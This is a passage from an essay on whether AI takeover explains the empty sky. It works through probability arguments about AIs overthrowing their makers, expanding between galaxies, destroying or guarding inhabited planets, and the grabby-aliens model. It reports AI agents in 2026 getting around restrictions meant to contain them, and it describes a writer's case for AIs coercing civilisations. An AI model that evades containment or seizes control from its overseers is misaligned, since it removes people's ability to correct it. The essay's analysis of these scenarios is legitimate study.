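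The same figures make it much harder to explain why nothing has expanded. One new civilisation a century adds up to about 50 million over the past five billion years. If AI overthrew nearly all of them, and only one AI in a million survived and spread, there would have been about 50 expansions in our Galaxy alone. The AI would have replaced its makers as the civilisation we should expect to see. In Garrett's virus scenario, for example, the makers die and the AI remains in control of their planet. He says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy.

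For AI to be the filter, then, nearly every AI must perish as well. Garrett allows for this, since a nuclear war started by AI could destroy both sides, but he doesn't show why it would happen almost every time. An AI could also perish by killing the people who run its power stations and chip factories before it could replace them. This could easily happen once, but it is hard to believe that it happened millions of times without exception, especially as an AI clever enough to overthrow its makers should usually notice that it still needs them.

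Bailey arrives at AI by ruling out other candidates. Natural disasters seem too rare, since he cites an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. He doubts that life rarely starts, because that would make the Earth special. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond, and humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons. That leaves technologies that are harder to control, above all AI. He acknowledges that no astrobiological evidence supports this.

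His case against a rare origin of life is weak, since typicality can't show that life starts often. His account of AI is also a problem. He uses instrumental convergence to argue that an AI would compete with its makers for resources, and says it might then look for more on other worlds, including Earth. An AI like that would expand, so it can't be the filter.

### Takeover without expansion

A weaker claim is that some AIs would take over without expanding. In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech described three scenarios in which this happens and gave them probabilities of 20, 5 and 2 per cent, figures he described as made up. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, the chance that an AI takes over but doesn't expand is 27 per cent, which makes *a* 73 per cent.

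The reply is that this explanation is quite plausible for a single AI but not for a large number of them, because the sky is silent only if every takeover ends this way. If *n* civilisations suffered a takeover, the chance that all of them ended this way is 0.27ⁿ. For five takeovers that is about 0.0014, or one in 700, and for twenty it is about 4 × 10⁻¹², or one in 240 billion.

This calculation assumes that each AI's outcome is independent of the others', which would be false if the outcomes had a common cause. If, for illustration, two of the 27 percentage points represent the possibility that nobody can travel between stars, the chance that nobody expands is at least two per cent, however many takeovers there are. With twenty takeovers, that is almost five billion times the chance calculated by assuming independence.

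The calculation is right if the 27 per cent means that about 27 in every 100 AIs would stay at home. If it means that we are 27 per cent confident that AIs in general would stay at home, the number of takeovers makes no difference. Leech's numbers are probably a mix of the two, as most guesses about unfamiliar things are. If the common cause stopped every civilisation from expanding, *a* and *b* would also be equal, and the silence would not be evidence about takeover.

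An AI could take over a planet without being able to cross space or wanting to. It could use what is already there, such as computers, money, weapons and people it can persuade or threaten. Travel to another star requires an industry that doesn't exist yet, and an AI that seized control only so that nobody could switch it off might have no reason to build one.

So *a* could be low even if *t* is high. Suppose that 99 per cent of civilisations lose control to AI, that only one such AI in a thousand expands, and that civilisations that keep control never expand. With a hundred civilisations, the chance of a silent sky is 91 per cent. If only one per cent lost control, that chance would be 99.9 per cent. Silence would therefore be only weak evidence that takeover is rare.

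In 2026, AI agents did several things their developers had not authorised, including getting around restrictions meant to contain them. This supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which a system sometimes takes access or information that nobody gave it because doing so helps with its task. It isn't evidence that these systems want unlimited resources, or that they would still want more after taking over a planet. Gallow calls for more empirical work on what AI systems will want, but so far researchers can only study systems that people can still switch off.

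## What an expanding AI would do with an inhabited planet

Premise 5 is that an AI spreading from star to star would absorb or destroy whatever it reached, including planets with life. If so, the survival of life on Earth shows that no such AI has ever come here. But if expanding AIs sometimes spare planets with life, one could have reached the solar system long ago.

An AI might use the planet for its matter and sunlight, destroy the inhabitants as possible rivals, leave them alone, or watch them and step in only if they cross some limit. Each policy needs a different motive and would leave different evidence for us to see today.

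### Extinction as a by-product

An AI could destroy a living planet without any ill will if more matter and energy would serve its goal and it had no reason to care about what lives there. Brin, in *Xenology*, imagines colonists who have lived in space so long that they regard a planet like Earth as building material and break it up by arranging collisions. Energy would not be a serious obstacle, because pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. An AI could also kill nearly everything on Earth without touching the planet, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors that block its light.

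An expanding AI would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, since the planet catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. It would lose more by leaving the planet intact, since Earth makes up about half the mass of the four inner planets. The AI might accept both losses if it cared even slightly about life, but otherwise it would have no reason to.

If such an AI had come, we would not be here, and the evidence that none came goes back much further than human history. Brin notes that only simple microbes lived on Earth for two billion years, and that even visitors who were just careless with their rubbish would have changed everything that followed. He adds that the asteroids look untouched and that nobody seems to have made Venus or Mars habitable. So it is very unlikely that an AI seeking raw material has reached the solar system at any time since life began.

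De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, thinks an AI would see us as neither a threat nor a resource, and would therefore ignore or study us. He expects AIs to spread thinly and leave no visible trace, because detectable signals waste resources. But an AI could ignore people and still use up their planet, much as people who drain a marsh ignore the insects in it. De Visscher's AIs also keep trying to become more intelligent and send out missions to gather physical resources, so it isn't clear why they would leave a large rocky planet unused.

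### Destroying rivals on purpose

An AI might instead attack because it fears what the inhabitants could become. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) argues that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a weak civilisation may suddenly overtake a strong one. It describes a game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays silent, and an alien civilisation that hears a broadcast can reply, keep quiet or strike. A strike ruins Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible threat. Every other outcome is worth nothing to either side, so the attacker's best move is to strike and Earth's is to stay silent. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who meet only once each do better by betraying the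 other.

Naudé's result follows directly from the values he chose. Striking wins because it costs nothing, contact has no benefits, and nobody else is watching.

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent suggests that something like natural selection operates between the stars. If attackers tend to find and destroy conspicuous species, most survivors will be inconspicuous, whether through prudence or lack of initiative. But Kent notes that other civilisations might notice an attack, or the sudden disappearance of a noisy civilisation, and target the attacker next. If that danger deterred every attacker, noisy civilisations would survive. Kent therefore expects a mixture of strategies and claims only that predation may have made conspicuous species much rarer. In one of his scenarios, a single predator dominates the Galaxy but stays as stealthy as it can.

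Kent's idea depends on inhabited planets being hard to find unless the inhabitants advertise themselves. That may be true for a hunter that searches from a few distant bases, but an AI that sent probes to every star would find the Earth even if no one here transmitted radio signals.

Machines that hunt life are usually called berserkers, after the machines in the novelist Fred Saberhagen's fiction, which are left over from an ancient war and go on copying themselves and killing everything alive. Brin considered them in a 1983 paper as a possible explanation for the silence. *Xenology* also describes a variant by Gregory Benford, in which a fearful species fills the Galaxy with probes that listen for new radio signals and then bomb the source.

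The berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's fiction are machines built to destroy all life. If they had reached the solar system, they could have attacked at any time in the past several billion years, and microbes would have been easier to destroy than a species with rockets. Our existence therefore rules out their arrival about as firmly as it rules out the arrival of an AI that wants raw material.

Benford's probes have a reason to wait, but the policy is strange. A machine trying to prevent rivals would be safer sterilising a planet early than waiting until its inhabitants were perhaps a century or two away from building advanced AI. Limited resources can hardly explain the delay, because machines that copy themselves could become numerous enough to attack every planet with life. Waiting makes more sense if the makers valued simple life and feared only technology.

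Our survival since the invention of radio is little evidence against distant probes, because they would not have had time to reach us. Suppose probes respond to the first broadcasts of *I Love Lucy*, in 1951. A probe ten light years away would receive them after ten years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, would take another hundred to get here. At that speed, only probes stationed within about seven light years would have arrived by 2026. Even at almost the speed of light, the limit would be about 37 light years. But a network that could police the whole Galaxy would probably have a probe at every star, including the Sun, and that one should have acted by now.

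Even if berserkers exist, they may not wipe out all their victims. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) quotes a paper's finding that "significant quantities of prey probes can persist throughout the Galaxy". Ellery explains that in the standard equations for predators and prey, both populations rise and fall without either dying out, because predators that eat most of their prey begin to starve, which lets the prey recover. This may be true of probes that feed on other probes, but it seems a poor model of berserkers, which could build copies of themselves from asteroids and wouldn't starve when they ran out of victims.

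### Leaving life alone

An AI might leave inhabited planets alone because it places some value on living things or can learn from them. In a 1983 paper quoted by Science Frontiers, Brin imagines an early civilisation teaching later ones to respect the hidden potential of life. He compares the silence to that of a nursery, where adults speak softly to avoid disturbing a dreaming child.

Such respect would explain why the Earth is untouched, but not why the sky looks empty. An AI that spared the Earth would also have to leave most of what we can see alone, or hide what it was doing. And if several AIs had come here independently, all of them would have to show the same respect.

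In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but deliberately hides from us, having set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen 2015) recounts Ball's prediction that we will never find the zookeepers, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

That prediction fits the empty sky, but it would fit almost any other failed search too. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people consider universal hiding only because it would explain the silence. *Against the Empire* (2008) dismisses all such scenarios as too speculative. That is a good reason not to build a research programme on them, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

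### A guardian with a limit

A zoo, in which aliens leave inhabited planets alone, would end as soon as one of them broke the rules. De Visscher thinks AI solves this problem because two AIs that met would try to absorb each other's intelligence and merge, leaving none to break the rules. He doesn't show that they would want to merge. Merging with a stranger could change an AI's goals, and an AI that cares about its goals has reason to avoid that.

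A single early AI could enforce a zoo without other civilizations' agreement. With a head start of a few million years, it could place machines around every star in the Galaxy before any other civilization began to expand, and impose its own rules on latecomers. But *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) mentions calculations suggesting that the total control needed for a zoo would break down across a galaxy. A message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the AI couldn't direct its machines from the centre. It would have to give them all the same instructions at the start and rely on them not to change.

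In the 2012 discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute suspected that civilisations are simply rare, but he also raised the possibility that most species like ours live inside the territory of an older species' "friendly" AI (the quotation marks are his). This AI would enforce a limited version of the "Prime Directive", the rule against interference in *Star Trek*. It would let younger species get as far as we have but stop them from colonising galaxies. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure what our civilisation should do if this were true.

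Another commenter described a more violent version called "The Berzerker's Garden". In this scenario, the first lasting civilisation in the Galaxy wanted both to expand and to preserve, so it buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet. Any younger civilisation that becomes willing and able to convert the Galaxy to its own purposes suddenly disappears. The guardians in the outposts have watched all of human history. They made their plans for us before our ancestors discovered fire, and will warn us before acting only if we are very lucky.

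These versions account for the long wait better than ordinary berserkers do. The guardian must want both to let life develop and to keep control of the Galaxy. Until somebody reached the limit, we would see an untouched planet and no sign of aliens. Radio, nuclear weapons and the first spacecraft to leave the Sun's neighbourhood evidently didn't cross the limit, if there is one. Today's AI hasn't either, unless the response is still on its way.

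### Does the silence imply domination?

One writer goes much further and infers from the lack of any sign of aliens that AIs usually come to dominate their civilisations and stop them from expanding. The writer argues that either we are the first civilisation or something holds the others back. On this view, evidence that humanity came early isn't evidence that it came first, and living creatures are too varied and quarrelsome for all of them to restrain themselves for millions of years. A powerful AI, by contrast, could have stable preferences and enforce them.

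An AI could stop a civilisation from expanding by persuading everyone, by killing everyone and then staying small itself, or by coercion. The writer thinks coercion is the most likely, because an AI might suppress expansion for many reasons, such as considering it dangerous, immoral or likely to corrupt its values. Civilisations would then survive but never become large enough to see. The writer also concludes that an AI that left people free to pursue their own ambitions probably can't last, since otherwise we would see the results throughout the sky, and that people working on AI safety should therefore try to make the coming domination more humane.

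If each civilisation builds its own dominating AI, nearly every one of those AIs must dislike expansion. If a thousand civilisations each had a 99 per cent chance of ending up under such an AI, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 23,000. The argument is that universal restraint among living creatures would be too much of a coincidence, but it depends on almost the same coincidence among their AIs. The AIs could all avoid expansion because every intelligent system discovers some danger in it, but then free civilisations would also have a reason to stay small.

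If a single early power holds everyone else back, the silence doesn't require a coincidence. But it would then be evidence only of one AI's preferences, not of what AIs typically do. A free civilisation with an obedient AI could be stable and still be invisible, because the older power would stop it from expanding.

The argument also gives too little weight to the possibility that we are first. Suppose someone sees only a 10 per cent chance that civilisations are rare, and a 1 per cent chance that AIs would suppress every visible expansion in a crowded universe. If we ignore other explanations, the silence raises the probability that civilisations are rare to 92 per cent. The two explanations would be equally likely only if this person had initially put the chance of such suppression in a crowded universe at about 11 per cent.

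### Could something be here already?

A guardian or an observer wouldn't need much equipment. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu consider probes between one and ten metres across that make no attempt to hide, since no search could rule out a superior technology that did. They assume an even chance that a given place contains such a probe. If people have searched a share *s* of it finely enough and found nothing, the probability that it contains none is 1/(2 − *s*). Their estimates date from 2011:

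| Place | Share searched finely enough | Probability of no probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70 to 100% | at least about 75% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most about 65% |
| Mars | at most 10% | about 50% |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | about 50% |

The last column depends heavily on starting from 50 per cent. Someone who began with a 1 per cent chance of a probe on the Moon, and accepted that people had searched half of it, would end with about 0.5 per cent. The estimate of how much of the Moon has been searched may also be too high, because a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder look much the same in pictures from orbit.

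Larger structures are easier to exclude. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, says that the Moon and Mars obviously have no cities or other kilometre-scale technology. For objects in orbit, it lists only one known series of searches, by Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes, around the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where the combined gravity of the two bodies lets a craft hold its position with little fuel. The searches ruled out objects above a size limit of between one and ten metres, provided they reflect more than a tenth of the light that falls on them.

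*The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of searches in the solar system "extremely low", although existing instruments could do many of the missing searches. Anything suspicious would be easier to check than a signal from another star, because a spacecraft could inspect it. *A glint in the eye* (2021) proposes searching archives of old photographic plates, and notes that probes might be in orbits that keep pace with the Earth's.

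Ellery expects self-replicating probes to mine asteroids, but doubts that we could tell from what they left behind. A machine that has to build a complete copy of itself must waste as little as possible, and it would repair or reuse old equipment. The clays that its chemical processes might produce also form naturally, although porcelain on an asteroid would be unmistakable. Many asteroids are already heaps of rubble, so signs of digging wouldn't stand out.

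Ellery thinks the Moon is a better place to look, because a probe could use its gravity to handle materials and wouldn't have to gather everything from scattered asteroids. The probe could build a simple nuclear reactor there, like Britain's old Magnox reactors, and the waste would leave unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium. He also suggests that, in exchange for what they took, the visitors may have buried a gift where only a technically advanced species would find it, perhaps a machine that can build anything.

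Geologists can at least test the reactor proposal by measuring lunar rock. But the proposal assumes that an ancient visitor used technology close to ours, so finding only ordinary rock would be weak evidence against visitors who used something different. It would also be weak evidence against a guardian that needed only a few small machines.

### What our survival leaves open

Our survival rules out that an AI that consumes every planet it reaches, or berserkers that kill all life, have arrived here. It also counts strongly against a machine in the solar system that attacks at the first radio signal. It doesn't rule out a discreet observer, or a guardian that would act only if we crossed a limit we haven't reached.

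Such possibilities weaken the argument from silence only if they are reasonably likely. In the earlier worked example most favourable to that argument, the silence lowered the probability that takeover is likely from 50 to 11 per cent. Suppose that the first AI to reach us determines what happens to us, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that it spares the Earth and keeps the sky looking empty. That would raise the 11 per cent figure only to 13 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would raise it to 24 per cent, because a universe full of takeovers could then quite easily look silent.

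A guarded Earth might mean that an AI had already taken over elsewhere and was hiding this from us. But the guardian could also be an AI that still obeyed its makers, and we couldn't tell the difference from here. In either case, the guardian might not protect us from our own AI. If it cared only about stopping rivals from spreading through the Galaxy, it could let an AI take over the Earth and step in only when that AI tried to leave.

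## Whether an expanding AI would have had time to arrive

Premise 6 requires that at least one expanding AI has had time to reach Earth or to become visible from here. Time is hardly a problem within the Milky Way, because even probes averaging one per cent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years. Suppose only one AI ever set out to fill the Galaxy, and it was equally likely to start at any time in the past five billion years. The chance that it started too recently to be here is at most 10 million divided by 5 billion, or 0.2 per cent. With two such AIs starting independently, the chance that both started too recently is at most 0.0004 per cent.

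An expanding AI would probably have had time to arrive even if its ships were slow. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a range of 50 million to a billion years for colonising the Galaxy at well below the speed of light. Even if it took a billion years, the chance that five AIs had all started too late to have arrived by now would be 0.03 per cent.

Only about one in a billion of the habitable planets in our past light cone is in the Milky Way, so nearly all the civilisations counted in N would have arisen in other galaxies. Their AIs could have reached us only if travel between galaxies is possible.

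### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, because the main difference is that the trip takes longer. They consider machines that nobody can build yet but known physics seems to allow. Their two main assumptions are that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, including intelligence and self-replication, and that any task can be automated. An AI that could run a planet without its makers would already have much of this technology.

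The energy would come from the Sun. Machines would mine Mercury and turn the material into mirrors orbiting the Sun, and each new mirror would supply power for more mining. If it took five years to turn rock into a working mirror, the whole planet would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, would then fire the probes, which would need no fuel to reach full speed.

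They would need fuel to stop, however, and this is the hard part. The fuel for the last stage of braking has to be slowed down too, so the mass at launch grows exponentially with speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a payload of only 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that an acorn can weigh a gram and still build an oak tree. With a fusion rocket, stopping that payload from half the speed of light takes a launch mass of 20 kilograms. From 80 per cent of light speed it takes 14 tonnes, and from 99 per cent over a billion tonnes. They therefore match each speed to a different rocket:

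| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the mirrors surround the Sun and turn a third of its output into useful energy. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes, as in Robert Freitas's cautious 1980 design, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the universe.

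The probes would fly straight to their target galaxies, build new launchers there and send copies to nearly every star at once. Two or three generations of copies would be enough to settle everything within reach. Having so few generations leaves much less opportunity for copies to drift from the original AI's goals, or for those that replicate fastest to take over, than if the probes spread from one star to the next.

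Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the design are the efficiency of the rockets and their estimate of how much dust lies between galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They allow for this by sending 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds. But the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as much, the farthest galaxies would need roughly 700 trillion probes each. They concede that it would then be difficult to get beyond the small group of galaxies around our own.

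If they are right about the dust, running the same calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Probes launched two billion years ago could have come from 2.6 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or from 17 million at 99 per cent. Probes launched five billion years ago at the higher speed could have come from 388 million. So even very rare expansions should have reached us. If one galaxy in a million had produced an expanding AI by two billion years ago, the chance that none had reached the Milky Way would be about 8 per cent at half the speed of light, and one in 18 million at 99 per cent.

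### How long we would see it coming

An expansion that hasn't arrived might still be visible. Suppose that an AI starts to expand at distance D from us, and that its probes travel at speed v. Light from the start of the expansion takes a time D/c to get here, where c is the speed of light, and the probes take D/v. The difference is the warning we would get:

warning time = D/v − D/c = D(1/v − 1/c)

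From 100,000 light years away, an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) would be visible for 900,000 years before it arrived. At 0.99c, we would have about 1,010 years of warning. The warning grows in proportion to distance, so an expansion at 0.99c from a billion light years away would be visible for about ten million years.

We can also work out what share of all expansions should be visible but not yet here. Assume that space is static and that expansions start at random places at a constant rate. Of those that started a time T ago, we can see the ones within a distance cT, and the ones within vT have already arrived. Both regions are spheres centred on us, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share that has arrived is (v/c)³. This leaves

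share visible but not arrived = 1 − (v/c)³

The share does not depend on T, so it is the same for all starting times combined as for any one of them. It is 87.5 per cent at 0.5c, 27 per cent at 0.9c and 3 per cent at 0.99c.

Now suppose we expect ten expansions in our past light cone. As in the formula for silence, the chance that no expansion of a given kind happened is exp(−x), where x is the expected number of that kind.

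| Speed | Chance that none has reached us | Chance of an empty sky, given that none has reached us | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 29% | 0.016% | 0.0045% |
| 0.9c | 0.07% | 7% | 0.0045% |
| 0.99c | 0.006% | 74% | 0.0045% |

The last column is the same at every speed because each expansion in our past light cone has either reached us or is visible. At higher speeds, an observer is more likely to have been reached already, but an observer who hasn't been reached is more likely to see an empty sky, and the two effects cancel exactly.

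The derivation assumes that space is static, that all expansions have the same speed, and that a galaxy looks different as soon as it is settled. Assuming static space makes little difference. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gets the same factor of 1 − (v/c)³ for an expanding universe and for any history of starting dates, as long as each expansion keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes. Coasting probes lose some of that speed as space expands, but a civilisation can maintain it by stopping in each galaxy to launch new probes. Olson also calculates that a delay of 100 million years before settled galaxies look different would change the apparent speed of an expansion by less than one per cent.

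### Too fast to see

A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* used the short warning time to explain why we see no aliens. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, an expansion from the far side of the Galaxy would be visible for only about 100 years before it arrived. The commenter guessed that humans will build superintelligent AI less than 200 years after becoming detectable. So a young civilisation would rarely see anyone else, even if every civilisation went on to expand, because young civilisations exist only where no expansion has arrived.

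This explains why people on an untouched planet would see nothing, but not why their planet is untouched. Others replied that something from one of the Galaxy's many older stars should have arrived long ago. One of them added that if intelligent life were common and expanded this fast, most civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe. The commenter found this worrying but wondered whether we really are late in that history.

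Survivors may or may not be entitled to take it as given that nothing has reached them; this is disputed. Even if they are, expansion must be extremely close to the speed of light to weaken the argument from silence much. In the earlier worked example most favourable to that argument, a crowded universe should contain 99 expansions if takeover is likely and one if it is unlikely. If they spread at 0.99c, a civilisation that none had reached would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing an empty sky in the first case and a 97 per cent chance in the second. The silence would then lower the probability that takeover is likely from 50 to 9 per cent, slightly further than before. At 0.999c, the chances are 74 and 99.7 per cent, and the probability falls only to 43 per cent.

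Nobody in the discussion knew how to stop a probe travelling at 0.999c. Stopping one with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket would require a launch mass of about 24 kilograms for each 30-gram payload. Dust seems a bigger obstacle, since smaller grains could destroy the probe at that speed.

### Are we early?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that humans appeared very early and that fast expansion explains why. They divide civilisations into loud (or "grabby") ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change what they occupy, and quiet ones, which do not do all three. In their model, loud civilisations start at random places, spread at a common speed until they meet one another, and never die out. No civilisation that sees an empty sky can arise inside their territory.

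The argument that we are early relies on hard steps, which make a planet's chance of producing a civilisation grow as a power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, six steps would put us among roughly the first tenth of civilisations to appear.

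If loud civilisations exist, it would be less surprising that we appeared so early in the universe's history, because anyone who sees an empty sky would have to arise before those civilisations fill the universe.

The usual alternative explanation for our early date is that planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for life. Many of these planets, for example, always have the same side facing their star and are exposed to its flares. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth. Most of these problems would matter little on a planet covered by ocean. But nobody has found life on such a planet, so both explanations rely on guesses about where life can arise.

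### Fitting the model

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

They estimate the power n, which sets how steeply the chance of a loud civilisation rises with time, from the Earth's history. If evolution had to fit e hard steps into about 5.4 billion years, the gap between steps and the time left over at the end would both average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. The Earth will remain suitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, which gives e = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives e = 12.5. The power for a whole region of space can differ from the number of steps on one planet, but their middle estimate of n is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

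Hanson and colleagues use our current date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often loud civilisations start. They assume that humans have some chance of starting a loud civilisation within the next ten million years, and that our time and place are typical of where such civilisations start. The method works even if humans never become loud. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, which you can do without jumping.

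Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that loud civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. In their model, such civilisations already hold between a third and a half of the universe by the time an average one starts. If they spread slowly, we should see some of their territory. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, found that the nearest such territory would typically cover about one per cent of the whole sky, give or take a factor of ten. One per cent is about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon, and nobody has seen anything like this.

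Olson's later paper gives a formula for the chance of seeing an expansion, which depends heavily on its speed. If half of the universe is already occupied, someone in the other half has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one expansion when expansions travel at 0.5c, 23 per cent at 0.9c and 2 per cent at 0.99c. An empty sky is therefore much more likely if they travel at well over half the speed of light.

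### Distant neighbours

If these estimates are right, loud civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Given the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, the civilisations' starting points are very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

If our descendants also expand, they should meet another loud civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years. In one scenario, with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1 per cent. If our descendants did not expand, the other civilisation would take roughly twice as long to reach Earth. Nobody alive today therefore needs to plan for the danger of an AI from another galaxy.

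Because the model fixes the number of loud civilisations, quiet ones can be common only if each civilisation has a very small chance of becoming loud. If that chance is 1/R, there are R civilisations like ours for every loud one. With n = 6 and expansion at close to the speed of light, R must be over 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy. R must be over ten million before we should expect one to be active now, even if civilisations last a million years on average.

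But if R is 10,000, humanity has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming loud. Someone who thinks our descendants have a decent chance of settling other galaxies should therefore expect that nobody else has ever lived in our own galaxy. Hanson and colleagues call these results discouraging for people searching for alien signals.

### Objections to the model

Hanson and colleagues admit that their model is probably too simple. It ignores the clustering of galaxies and assumes that all civilisations expand at the same speed and that no part of an expansion ever stops or dies. Their approximation for how the birth rate changes over time is also least reliable if humanity is among the first civilisations to arise. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which presents another three-parameter model, defends simplicity by arguing that each extra assumption gives critics another excuse to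 dismiss the idea. However, Hanson and colleagues fit their three parameters to the Earth's history, our date and the empty sky, which leaves little other evidence for testing their model.

David Kipping questions the hard steps. According to Hanson's reply in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping thinks that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, and that we see no loud civilisations because the chance of becoming one is incredibly small. Hanson replies that there would then be a huge number of intelligent species among the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe. The chance of becoming loud would have to be so small that almost none of them did, which is the usual difficulty with a late filter. Kipping's proposal is possible, but if it is true, humanity is also very unlikely to settle other stars.

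Another objection is to the assumption that our date is a random draw from the dates at which loud civilisations start. This gives each civilisation equal weight, regardless of its population or when it exists, and it isn't obvious why we should reason this way. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and showed how its results depend on the rule we use to reason about our own place among observers. Hanson reports in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that when Cook used the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were drawn at random from the actual observers in some group, he couldn't reproduce the conclusion that loud civilisations lie in our future. Hanson disputes part of Cook's analysis. Even so, our early date is much weaker evidence for loud civilisations than the detailed numbers might suggest.

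The estimate of speed also depends on the rule. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses the self-indication assumption, which multiplies the probability of each speed by 1/v³ because slower expansion leaves room for more civilisations like ours. Someone who thought 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would become 99.9 per cent sure of 0.1c. But slow expansions are also easier to see before they arrive. If astronomers were sure to spot every expansion in our past light cone and found none, the two effects would cancel, returning the person to even odds. This is also why the last column of the table for ten expansions is the same at every speed. If astronomers would have spotted only half of the expansions, the probability of 0.1c would be about 63 per cent. On this reasoning, the empty sky cannot show that loud civilisations are fast,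 because at best it reverses the earlier shift towards slow ones.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises the different difficulty that if most of the universe is full and our part is empty, we don't live in a typical region. This conflicts with the cosmological principle that the universe looks much the same from everywhere. Supporters answer that nobody like us could have arisen in the full regions. Unlike many explanations of the silence, this one can in principle be tested by searching distant galaxies.

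The model also assumes that we would notice the territory of a loud civilisation. Ivliev disputes this because he expects expansion to be quiet. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes may be too subtle for anyone to have noticed so far. In that case, we could not infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, and astronomers might one day find long circular arcs where occupied and unoccupied regions meet.

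### If the loud civilisations are AIs

The model applies to a loud civilisation whoever controls it. Its 1/R is q in the formula for silence, and q covers expansion with or without a takeover. A commenter on Cook's *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* likewise thought an AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would probably become grabby.

Suppose every loud civilisation is an AI that overthrew its makers. The dates, distances and speeds in the model stay the same, so such AIs would already control nearly half of the universe, yet our sky could still look empty. The sky would look just as empty if every loud civilisation had kept control of its AI.

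The model does conflict with the combined beliefs that takeover is likely, that AIs usually expand afterwards, and that our Galaxy has had many civilisations. If half of all civilisations suffer a takeover and three-quarters of those AIs then expand, q is at least 0.375, so R is at most 2.7. The expected number of other civilisations that have ever existed in our Galaxy is then below 0.0003. Premise 1 would be false for our Galaxy, and the absence of alien machines here would be no evidence that AIs rarely seize power.

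AIs may also fit some of the model's assumptions better than living settlers do. Olson expects nearly all expanding civilisations to travel at about the same speed, because going faster becomes much harder near some practical limit. He thinks a superintelligence could probably reach high speeds. The model also assumes that expansion never stops, which is harder to justify because an AI could reach its goal or change it.

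If an AI took over Earth and expanded, it would become one of the loud civilisations in the model. It could fill between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before it met its neighbours, roughly the territory humans could have settled if they had kept control. In either case, other civilisations or their AIs would take the galaxies beyond.

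## Whether we would see an expansion that had not reached us

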